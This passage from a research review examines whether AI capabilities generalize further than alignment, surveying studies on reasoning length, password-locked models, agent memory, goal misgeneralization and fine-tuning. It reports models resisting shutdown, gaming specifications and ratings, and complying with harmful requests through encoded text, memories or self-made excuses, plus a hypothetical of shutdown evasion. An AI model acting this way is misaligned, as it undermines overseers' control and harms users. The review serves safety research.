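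The acceleration may also have more to do with OpenAI than with how models learn. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. In about March 2026 it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research arriving at once. gw suggests that the company fixed its problems, applied a backlog of improvements and then used computing power that had become available in the meantime. gw does not claim to have proved this, but considers it the default explanation.

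Whatever the cause, this is a bend over months in a trend across separately trained models, not a capability jump within one training run. It also does not show that any model's abilities rose abruptly, because pretraining loss and measured capability can diverge. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The difference in scores came largely from reinforcement learning.

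The two kinds of measure have changed pace at different times. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The research group Epoch AI found that capabilities accelerated on several metrics during that period, as companies introduced models that write out their reasoning. Another metric, based on programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. In 2026 the pattern reversed. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the loss departed from its earlier trend while two broad capability indexes did not. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output.

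*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how much progress does not show up in the loss. Among reasoning models with publicly available weights, capability scores at a given perplexity rose about half as fast (plausibly 35% to 75%) as the scores of the best such models. An experimenter who tracked only the loss could therefore miss a large gain from reinforcement learning, which is also the training stage most likely to change how a model pursues goals.

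A smooth loss curve also gives little indication of which abilities will come next. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values. Even if every ability arrives gradually, developers need to know which dangerous ones to test for.

### How much suddenness the threat needs

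Krakovna and her colleagues treat a discrete transition as an optional part of the sharp left turn, and Byrnes also writes that the turn need not happen overnight. Showing that a capability gain was gradual would therefore refute the most dramatic version of the threat but not the central one.

Suddenness matters mainly because it limits how long people have to react. A gain that takes six months is gradual for a team that tests its model every week, but a team that tests only at release could see the whole gain appear between one version and the next. Whether a transition is too fast to handle depends on the shape of the capability curve, how often developers measure, and how quickly they can respond.

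A gradual gain in one skill can also have sudden effects on many tasks. Krakovna and her colleagues suggest that a system might improve at various skills while one missing skill holds it back. If a task requires five skills, and the system applies four of them correctly 95% of the time and the fifth only 5% of the time, it completes the task about 4% of the time. Raising the fifth skill to 95% increases the completion rate to 77%. Every other task that depends on that skill would improve at around the same time, so the system could seem to become more capable in general.

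Incentives can also create a threshold in a system's behavior. Suppose that evading shutdown takes ten steps, and that a failed attempt would lead the developers to retrain the system. As its reliability at each step rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of completing all ten rises from 11% to 60%. A system that wanted to avoid shutdown might reasonably accept shutdown at 11% and resist at 60%. Its behavior would then change abruptly, even though its skill had grown smoothly and its goals had not changed. To detect this in a laboratory, researchers would need to measure the system's chance of succeeding at evasion separately from how often it tries.

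## Capability gains without retraining: memory, tools and longer reasoning

A model can become more capable without any change to its parameters. Given a notebook, a search tool or more time to reason, it may solve problems it could not solve before. Krakovna and her colleagues expect capabilities to generalize far when learning happens outside gradient descent, much as human culture outpaced genetic evolution. A system might write documents to itself, search for the prompts that make it perform best, or accumulate memories until its knowledge reaches a critical point. Giving the system no memory might not prevent this, because its outputs affect the world and some of that information returns in later inputs.

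A capability gain without retraining could be sudden if one missing piece was holding back many skills, a situation called a capability overhang. The missing piece could be an explanation of how to reason step by step in some field, which would let the system do a week's worth of thinking with the computation it used to need for a day's worth. It could also be situational awareness, which is a system's knowledge of its own place in the world and of how its developers train and use it. Alignment techniques that work by adjusting parameters have no chance to respond to such a gain.

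Because memory, tools and longer reasoning add capabilities without retraining, researchers can test the same model with and without the gain. Any difference cannot come from later training eroding earlier safety training, which was the main ambiguity in Sun and colleagues' method for producing a sudden gain.

### Switching a capability on and off

Reasoning is the easiest capability to switch on and off. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can turn this off or limit its length. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B scored 63% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination with thinking on and 24% with it off. This is a large gain from a small change to the prompt, but the switch doesn't fully separate the two modes. With thinking off, the model still wrote about 4,000 tokens per problem, compared with about 11,400 with it on.

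Raising a model's effort setting may not make it reason for longer. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), two models wrote almost the same amount on arithmetic problems at low and high effort, which suggests that the setting acts mainly as an upper limit on length. Researchers therefore need to record how long the model actually reasoned and whether its performance improved.

A password gives more control over which skill appears. To test whether evaluators could uncover a model's hidden abilities, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter coding model to imitate the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model unless the prompt contained a password. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, they report trying to recover the hidden skill without the password. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often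 recovered most of the skill, and unlocking one skill could unlock others, even those behind different passwords. An alignment experimenter who locked a skill and then gave the model safety training might therefore unlock it by accident.

| Switch | What it holds constant | What it changes besides capability |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning budget | Parameters and question | The amount of its own text the model reads before answering |
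| Thinking on or off | Parameters and question | The style of answer, because developers train the two modes on different examples |
| Memory | Parameters and task | The length of the prompt, and the past behavior it offers to copy |
| Tools | Parameters and request | The instructions, and the opportunities to do harm |
| Password | Parameters and task | The cue in the prompt; the earlier training that hid the skill may also have affected alignment |

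### Longer reasoning and stated attitudes

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave several reasoning models 15 safety tests at different reasoning budgets. In one test, Survival Instinct, a typical question asks whether the model is okay with its developers' decision to unplug it after building a better assistant. As reasoning grew longer, Claude Sonnet 4's rate of accepting answers fell from 60% to 47%, while the rate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 72% to 76% and DeepSeek R1's stayed at about 71–72%.

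Soares and Yudkowsky would expect acceptance of shutdown to fail first, but Sonnet 4's reasons do not fit their argument well. With a long reasoning budget, it wrote of "a deep reluctance" about no longer being able to interact with and help people, and often questioned whether the preference was real. It did not reason that shutdown would stop it from finishing a task. Gema and colleagues focused on Survival Instinct because its trend was clear, while most of the other safety tests showed flat or noisy trends. One clear decline among so many comparisons is weaker evidence than it would be if Survival Instinct had been the only test.

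Longer reasoning does not always make a model more capable, either. The same researchers asked models to count two pieces of fruit in a prompt that contained irrelevant mathematics. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as it reasoned longer. A change in alignment at a high reasoning budget could therefore come from distraction rather than greater capability.

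In Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues' *Think Before You Lie* (2026), reasoning had the opposite effect. The researchers gave models dilemmas in which honesty would leave the user worse off. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. Open models from three families recommended honesty more often when they reasoned first, and generally more often the longer they reasoned. Reasoning also helped Gemini 3 Flash, but the size of its reasoning budget hardly mattered.

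Better arguments for honesty do not seem to explain this. Yuan and colleagues gave another model the reasoning with the decision removed and asked it to predict the recommendation. Its predictions were right about 97% of the time for honest recommendations but only 53%, about chance, for deceptive ones. Deceptive recommendations were also much easier to reverse by rewording the question or sampling another answer. They suggest that reasoning moves a model towards its more stable answers, which in these models are usually honest. If so, more reasoning would make harmful answers more likely in a model whose training had made those answers the stable ones.

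### Longer reasoning and what models do

Both of those studies measured what models say they would accept or recommend. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) came closer to measuring what they do. Specification gaming means scoring well in a way that developers or users did not intend. In one of the paper's eight tasks, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Most of the exploits were easy to carry out, which helps to separate a model's willingness to cheat from its ability to do so.

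All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort cheated more at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also cheated less with more reasoning on at least one task. The two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates with no reasoning, so cheating did not simply rise with capability. Reinforcement learning had a more consistent effect. In four pairs of open models, the version with this training cheated 32% to 170% more often than the version without it.

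More reasoning can also reduce the effect of a bad instruction on a model. In a follow-up experiment, *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) compared models with and without a mandate to pursue profit. The mandate worsened o4-mini's behavior by about 20 percentage points at low and default reasoning effort, but by only about 3 at high effort. Each condition had only ten trials, so the size of this difference is very uncertain.

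*When Thinking Backfires* (2025), which measured capability and alignment together, reports the result that looks most like a small sharp left turn. In four Qwen3 models, turning thinking on raised both mathematical accuracy and the misalignment rate. But the paper's rather ordinary explanation is that when a request was harmful, the models worked out in detail how to satisfy the user and overlooked the safety constraint.

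Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked for a cause of similar failures inside the model. They trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to estimate how likely the model was to refuse. When poorly aligned reasoning models were given harmful requests, this estimate stayed high during the reasoning and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Refusals became more common when the researchers cut the reasoning short, and also when they suppressed a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another.

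These models apparently recognized the harm but complied anyway, which could have happened without their reasoning their way to a motive for complying. Better-aligned models, including thinking versions of Qwen3, showed little or no drop, so long reasoning alone does not remove refusals. The cliff may therefore not explain the Qwen3 results in *When Thinking Backfires*.

### Whether the failures become more purposeful

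In a sharp left turn, a more capable system would pursue the wrong goal competently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether failures look purposeful by giving models the same question at least 30 times and dividing their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. They measured it in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on science questions, programming tasks and safety tests.

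Failures were more incoherent on questions that models reasoned about for longer. Harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were much more incoherent, although about equally accurate. But when the researchers raised the reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. This was the only one of the three comparisons in which the researchers intervened, and it gives little support to the idea that longer reasoning causes random failures.

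The measure can also hide a rare but purposeful failure. Suppose a model accepts shutdown in nine attempts out of ten, with acceptance scored as 1 and resistance as 0. Its average score is 0.9, so bias² is 0.01, variance is 0.09, and error-incoherence is 90%. The result is the same whether the one failure was a random slip or a planned evasion. Hägele and colleagues believe the training goals relevant to their tasks were not seriously wrong. They expect consistent errors to matter more where developers reward the wrong thing.

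### Memory and tools

Memory comes closer to the written notes that Krakovna and her colleagues had in mind. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on programming problems and write down strategies from its attempts. When they put these strategies in its prompt and asked it for harmful code, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the rate to 66.9%.

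A longer prompt might have caused some of this by drawing attention away from the safety instructions. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled for length by giving web agents memories of harmless tasks, then replacing the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful browser tasks each agent carried out.

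| Model | No memory | Memory of harmless tasks | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the memories therefore caused most of the increase. The memories contain both knowledge and examples of behavior, and the researchers attribute the increase mostly to the examples, which show an agent carrying out every task. When they added memories of refusing harmful tasks, the increase largely disappeared, though the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. The increase looks more like the result of copying a pattern than of a new skill overriding an old restraint.

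Some of the increase came from fixed formatting errors rather than a loss of alignment. Zhao and colleagues read cases that had changed from safe to unsafe and found that, in some, the memory had only corrected a formatting error that had kept the agent from acting. In household tasks, this was the main cause of 18% to 39% of the changes, depending on the model. A test that counts only completed harm will therefore rate an agent as safe when it was merely unable to act.

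Memory can also produce an abrupt failure. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten questions after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it began to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports a similar drift in agents that keep earning high rewards for deviating from the rules. The refund agent lost an alignment property because it learned something useful for scoring well, which is the right causal order for a sharp left turn. But it learned only one strategy for one job, and a single simulation with ten questions per test is weak evidence about timing.

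Changing how an agent uses its model can reduce refusals without changing the model. Shao and colleagues had a program search for the workflow that solved the most coding problems. The best one ran the same model three times and chose among the answers. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. A drop of about this size could occur even if the model remained just as likely to refuse on each attempt. If the three attempts were independent and the final step always preferred an answer to a refusal, the system would refuse only when all three attempts did, or about 4.8% of the time (0.363³).

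The evidence on tools is less informative about alignment. In Shao and colleagues' tests, agents that built tools and later reused them behaved unsafely in about 65% of cases. Many of these failures were security mistakes, such as unpacking a file without checking where its contents would go. An agent can make that mistake even when it intends to protect its user.

### Whether a switched-on skill counts as new

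Because the parameters do not change, any failure in these experiments shows that an alignment property did not extend to the new conditions, not that training destroyed it. *MemEvoBench* (2026), for example, tests agents whose memory pools simulate the result of harmful drift. Unsafe behavior fell substantially when the researchers removed the memory, so the safer disposition was still there. This matches Soares's description of an alignment property that was shallow all along.

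The weakness of the method is that the model may have had the skill when its developers aligned it. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, but not if the prompt supplies the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate like a professional, but could not include a French–English dictionary. By this standard, a longer reasoning budget mostly reveals what the model could already do, and a password is designed to do so. Notes that contain new knowledge and examples that teach a model to read altered text are more like the dictionary, so the gain comes from the model and prompt together.

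Whether unlocking skills in a finished model is a fair test of the sharp left turn depends on which version researchers want to study. It is a fair test of an overhang, in which the model already has skills that appear only with the right input. Soares also has in mind training that produces a more general reasoner than the one developers aligned, and unlocking skills in a finished model can't reproduce that.

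Even a test of the overhang requires that safety training did not cover the model with the added capability switched on. Developers may well have trained a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests with thinking on, in which case turning thinking on puts the model back in conditions its safety training covered. Outside researchers usually cannot check this for commercial models, but they can control it by doing the safety training themselves on an open model, without the memory or tool they plan to add later.

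## Experiments in which competence carries over and alignment does not

Researchers can also leave a trained system unchanged and change the situation it faces. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2021, a year before Soares described the sharp left turn, and used agents that play simple video games. They demonstrated goal misgeneralization, in which a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one its developers tried to teach. More recent experiments look for similar cases in language models, where competence carries over and alignment does not.

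### The agent that ran past the coin

In the game CoinRun, the player runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 automatically generated levels for 200 million steps. Only the coin earned a reward, and it was always at the right-hand end, so running right earned the same reward as seeking the coin. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

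An agent that simply runs right will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate means little without a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeats the experiment, reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it.

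Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving right. When they made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But its critic, the component that estimates future reward and guides training, gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall. The critic and the policy, which chooses the agent's actions, had learned different substitutes for the coin, so predictions of the agent's behavior based on the critic's estimates would have been wrong.

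In another of their games, the agent earns rewards by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. This looks a little like the instrumental incentives in Soares and Yudkowsky's argument, because keys are useful only for opening chests, but the agent probably valued them because collecting them had led to reward in training, not because it had worked out what they were for.

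To distinguish a wrong goal from mere incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One is that the agent is pursuing some goal, and the other is that it is following fixed rules about how to react to what it observes. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward and

p(τ | goal-directed) > p(τ | fixed rules)

They tested this on artificial paths across a grid. A path that went efficiently to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for a random path. The calculation is impractical in a game as complex as CoinRun, so whether the agent is goal-directed there is judged by watching what it does.

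Unlike in a sharp left turn, the CoinRun agent gained no capability between training and testing, and it may never have had the intended goal. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. They also let the agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which improved its performance. But with methods that used its internal state to decide when to ask, the agent asked only after making mistakes, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to get early warning from a model's internal state.

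### How much variety prevents the failure

More varied training can prevent the failure in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level went for coins anywhere in the level.

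A few such levels are not always enough, and Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove why. Suppose that a fraction α of training levels can expose the wrong goal, and that the total reward on any level lies between 0 and 1. An agent with the wrong goal can still do perfectly on all the other levels, so

average reward lost ≤ α

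Training rarely finds the best possible agent. If it stops within ε of the best average reward, and α is no larger than ε, the agent can end up with the wrong goal. The theorem shows only that this can happen. In experiments, agents in two of three maze games kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10% of training levels could expose it, while in the third game 1% was enough.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the best achievable reward on a level minus the reward the agent gets. If a mouse always runs to the corner where the cheese usually is, its regret is high whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the training program gives it more of those levels. In the mouse maze, every version of the method they tried worked when only 1% of the original levels could expose the wrong goal. In the game with keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training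 because its estimate of the achievable reward was wrong.

The method also requires situations that expose the wrong goal, and a correct reward in them. Developers can create such a situation by moving a piece of cheese, but they can't safely give a powerful system a real chance to escape their control.

### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

Goal misgeneralization would be less worrying if developers could predict which wrong goal an agent would learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favoring color over shape. In a much larger study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that agents tended to favor shape over color. They trained 108 agents, most of them on two different goals in succession, to reach colored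 shapes in mazes, then tested them on 276 pairs of objects.

The agents' choices were orderly, although nothing in training had required this. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs they had held back, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Agents also continued to favor features of their first goal after training on the second. A simple model predicted an agent's preferences well from its training history, even for kinds of training that the model had not been fitted to. This is some evidence that goals in new situations need not be arbitrary, though these agents could only walk to colored shapes, so they had few possible goals.

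### The same questions under a different label

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, produced a failure in a small language model using the same science questions under two labels, A and B. They first fine-tuned the model to imitate two characters. Alice answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, while Bob does the reverse. The model then answered as each character about half the time and got 40% of questions right under either label. Next, they trained it with reinforcement learning on questions labeled A, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose to 63% under label A and fell to zero under label B.

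If the model acts as Alice with probability w₁ and as Bob with probability w₂, and they earn average rewards of r₁ and r₂ on the training questions, then

expected reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

Training makes the character that gets more reward more likely. That character's behavior under the other label does not affect the expected reward, so training does not correct it. In another version, the characters refused questions dated after a certain year. Training on questions from 2025 and then 2026 fixed the behavior for each year in turn, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout.

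In this experiment, unlike in CoinRun, the training that improved one score also caused the failure elsewhere. But Barzdukas and colleagues had built both characters into the model beforehand. The model also scored about 65% before this training, so reinforcement learning restored an ability rather than adding one. The experiment shows that training can select a disposition that fails elsewhere, but not that ordinary training creates such dispositions.

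### Teaching models a new form of text

None of these systems lost an alignment property that developers train for and test, such as refusing harmful requests. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) studied refusal directly in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*. They altered text with a fixed rule that changes how it looks but keeps its meaning, so a program can always turn the altered text back into English. They taught models to work in the altered text, either by fine-tuning them or by putting examples in the prompt. They then gave the models the same exam questions and harmful requests in both ordinary English and the altered text.

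The table shows percentage scores after fine-tuning, first on ordinary text and then on altered text. Each test had 100 items, and the scores are averages over three runs. An answer counted as harmful compliance only if two other language models both judged it harmful enough.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Science (ARC-Challenge) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
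| GPT-4.1 mini | 63 → 53 | 89 → 90 | 83 → 88 | 13.3 → 74.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 35 → 37 | 57 → 72 | 63 → 64 | 3.7 → 67.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 37 → 28 | 79 → 65 | 55 → 55 | 18.7 → 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55 → 40 | 75 → 68 | 75 → 5 | 3.7 → 67.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 → 29 | 75 → 69 | 53 → 54 | 80.3 → 78.0 |

GPT-4.1 mini is the clearest case, and it was fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service, which has safety checks. Two other models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet, learned the altered text only from examples in the prompt. Gemini 3 Flash lost at most about seven points on any exam, while its rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 2.3% to 43.0%. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate rose from 0% to 12%.

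There were exceptions. Mistral-7B complied with about 80% of harmful requests in ordinary text, so it had few refusals to lose. Qwen2.5-7B became more harmful in altered text but lost almost all its mathematical ability there, so its competence in that subject did not carry over. GPT-5.3 Instant, another model that learned from the prompt, complied with only 1% of harmful requests and usually refused in ordinary English. In three-turn conversations, Llama3-8B's harmful compliance was only about 5 points higher in altered text than in ordinary text, although the same kind of training had produced the 64-point gap in the table.

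Exam accuracy and harmful compliance are different kinds of score, so a fall in one is hard to compare with a rise in the other. Li and colleagues therefore rewrote the harmful requests as harmless ones of the same form. For example, a request for an article on how to traffic endangered species became a request for one on how to protect them. Four of the fine-tuned models carried out these harmless requests almost as often in altered text as in ordinary text, with a drop of at most 4.4 points, so difficulty with the format doesn't explain the change in how they handled harmful requests.

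### What the training curves show

The researchers followed one fine-tuning run of Llama3-8B from start to finish. The model's exam scores in altered text rose quickly from near zero towards its scores in ordinary text. Its compliance with harmful requests in altered text also rose steeply and then leveled off, while in ordinary text it stayed low.

Before training, the model gave no harmful answers in altered text because it could not use altered text at all, not because it refused. The curves' resemblance to a small sharp left turn is therefore misleading. In Soares's terms, the new ability revealed that the model's refusals were shallow, but did not break them.

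Results from corrupting the altered text support the idea that harmful compliance depends on understanding the text. When the researchers deleted or replaced enough symbols to bring exam scores close to zero, harmful compliance nearly disappeared too. When they instead added extra symbols, harmful compliance was still 36% at the highest level of corruption, although exam scores were again close to zero. Following the gist of a request probably requires a less precise reading than answering an exam question.

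### How much the harmful examples matter

The main results have an obvious weakness. Harmful requests with compliant answers, all in altered text, made up 10% of the fine-tuning data and the same proportion of the examples in the prompts, so the models could have learned directly from these examples to comply in altered text. Li and colleagues tested this possibility by varying the training of Llama3-8B.

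| Training of Llama3-8B in altered text | Harmful compliance, ordinary text | Harmful compliance, altered text |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful examples | 1.7% | 40.3% |
| 5% harmful examples | 2.0% | 61.3% |
| 10% harmful examples | 3.7% | 67.7% |
| 20% harmful examples | 5.3% | 79.7% |
| Refusals added in ordinary text | 1.7% | 38.3% |
| Refusals added in altered text | 1.0% | 8.3% |

Harmful examples made the gap larger, but a gap of almost 39 points remained without them. The model still refused nearly all harmful requests in ordinary text, so the general erosion of safety training that ordinary fine-tuning can cause can't explain this gap.

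The results from prompts are less consistent. When the prompt contained only harmless examples, Gemini 3 Flash's harmful compliance rose from 1% to 11%, much less than in the main experiment. Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 0% to 28%, more than when the prompt included harmful examples. Li and colleagues take this to mean that altered text can get past some of the model's safeguards by itself, but that doesn't explain why removing harmful examples would make the model more compliant. The effect appears to exist without harmful examples, but its size is uncertain.

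### Whether refusal had a fair chance

The fine-tuning experiments also compare problem solving, which the researchers taught in altered text, with refusal, which they did not. About 70% of the harmless training examples came from collections of exam, science and mathematics problems similar to those in the tests. In the run without harmful examples, the model practiced such problems in altered text thousands of times but never practiced refusing there, so it is unsurprising that the two did not carry over equally well.

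The last two rows of the table support this. Extra refusals in ordinary text made almost no difference, while the same refusals in altered text reduced harmful compliance to 8.3% without lowering exam scores. The existing alignment technique therefore worked once the researchers applied it to the new format, whereas under the strong form of Krakovna and her colleagues' second claim, alignment would have needed a qualitatively new technique.

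Prompts give a fairer comparison, because a few pages of examples can teach a model a format but hardly any mathematics. When all the examples were harmless, Gemini 3 Flash scored within six points of its ordinary exam results, but its compliance with harmful requests still rose by ten points. This is weaker evidence than the headline figure of 43%, but it is more relevant to whether existing skills carry over more easily than existing refusals.

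The format of the answers matters too. In the main fine-tuning experiments, the models learned to restate harmless questions in ordinary English before answering, but not to restate harmful requests. When Li and colleagues trained Llama3-8B without harmful examples and had it restate every request first, its compliance with harmful requests in altered text fell from 40.3% to 14.3%. In Gemma-7B, the gap between altered and ordinary text shrank to three points. When neither kind of request was restated, the gap was about as large as before.

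The main experiments did not use restatement because it reactivates the refusals a model learned in ordinary text. This is informative about the sharp left turn because it shows that the model still had the disposition to refuse, and that seeing the request in familiar words was often enough to trigger it.

Measurements inside Llama3-8B support the same conclusion. The researchers trained a probe on ordinary text to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, and it was almost perfect on such text. On altered text it was clearly less accurate, and in the early layers it was no better than chance. The researchers then copied some of the model's internal activity from the ordinary version of a harmful request into its processing of the altered version. This reduced harmful compliance from 52% to 2% in the model trained without harmful examples, so the weaker internal signal of harm was at least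 part of the cause of that compliance. In the refusal cliff that Yin and colleagues found, by contrast, the signal was strong until just before the answer.

### Sycophancy and fairness

Li and colleagues also tested two alignment properties unrelated to harmful requests. One is resistance to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user instead of giving the best-supported answer. The other is fairness when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. For example, a question might mention a janitor and a professor and ask who did better in high school. Choosing the professor counts as a stereotyped answer.

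| Model | Sycophantic answers, ordinary → altered | Stereotyped answers, ordinary → altered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, examples in the prompt | 52.0% → 68.7% | 2.0% → 15.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned | 56.0% → 70.3% | 7.3% → 28.7% |

These results make it less likely that the asymmetry is limited to refusals. But they are harder to separate from a loss of competence than refusals are, because a model that is worse at reading altered text might miss that a question has no answer, or default to the opinion the user has just stated. Both models also lost some accuracy on general knowledge questions in altered text. The researchers did not report results for these two tests without harmful examples in the training data or prompt, so we don't know how much of the change depends on those examples.

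### What survives of the asymmetry claim

The experiments support a limited version of the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment. A model can learn to use its skills in a new form of text while its refusals carry over less fully, even if it is shown no harmful examples. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern with other reversible rules, and in models with 31 and 70 billion parameters. Developers who test refusals only in ordinary text could miss the problem.

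The models learned a new format rather than gaining general ability, so these results do not show that a more intelligent model becomes less aligned. Fine-tuning without harmful examples lowered Llama3-8B's exam scores in ordinary text by 8 to 15 points. Refusal is also a poor test of Soares and Yudkowsky's argument about restraints that obstruct a system's own goals. A model that stops refusing may just be following instructions, and nothing in these results suggests that the models were pursuing any other goal.

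## What later task training does to safety training

Once a model has learned to refuse harmful requests, developers or their customers usually train it further on mathematics, code or customer service. This changes the parameters that produce the refusals, so refusals can weaken even if the model learns very little. An experimenter who sees refusals fall during a capability gain therefore needs to know how far they would have fallen without the gain.

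### Harmless data can weaken refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that supervised fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. The harmless data came from standard sets of instructions and answers that any developer might use to adapt a model. Harmful examples also have this effect, which was less surprising.

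*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews the explanations researchers have offered since. Several describe safety training as shallow, mostly affecting the first few words of an answer and a small share of the parameters, so a modest update can disturb it. Models also tend to slip back toward what they learned in pretraining, which used far more data. The damage from fine-tuning depends partly on what the new data contains and how closely it resembles the safety training data. None of these explanations requires the model to become more capable.

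### Learning to reason by imitation

Some of the largest reported losses of safety come from teaching models to reason by having them imitate long solutions. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) compared reasoning models with the ordinary models they were trained from on StrongReject, a set of 313 harmful requests. The ordinary models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, and the reasoning models to between 60% and 95%. One of the reasoning models, s1.1-7B, had learned to reason from only 1,000 worked problems in science, mathematics and puzzles. Yong and Bach counted a mostly unhelpful answer as harmful if it contained one useful detail. This raises the percentages but does not explain the gap, because they judged both groups the same way.

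The reasoning models could still recognize harmful requests, classifying 95% to 99% of them as unsafe when Yong and Bach asked directly. But their reasoning often identified a request as harmful and then made up a justification for answering it. For example, when a request asked how to steal credit card details from a store's customers, one model assumed that the user was a security professional testing the store's defenses. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, after the "jailbreak" prompts users write to get around a model's restrictions. It occurred in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model.

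This resembles the causal link in a sharp left turn, because the model uses a newly trained skill to justify bypassing a restraint. To test whether the excuses mattered, the researchers stopped s1.1-7B after an excuse and had it rewrite that sentence until the excuse was gone. The original sentences shifted the model's internal activity toward compliance and weakened its internal signal of harm, while the rewritten ones did neither. But s1.1-7B already leaned strongly toward compliance at the end of the user's request, before it wrote any reasoning, so the excuses explain only part of the loss of safety.

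The loss was also easy to prevent. When Yong and Bach repeated s1.1-7B's training with 50 examples of safety reasoning added to the original 1,000, harmful answers fell from 80.2% to 4.9% and the model reasoned as well as before. A model can therefore gain this reasoning skill and keep refusing if a little of its training data covers refusals.

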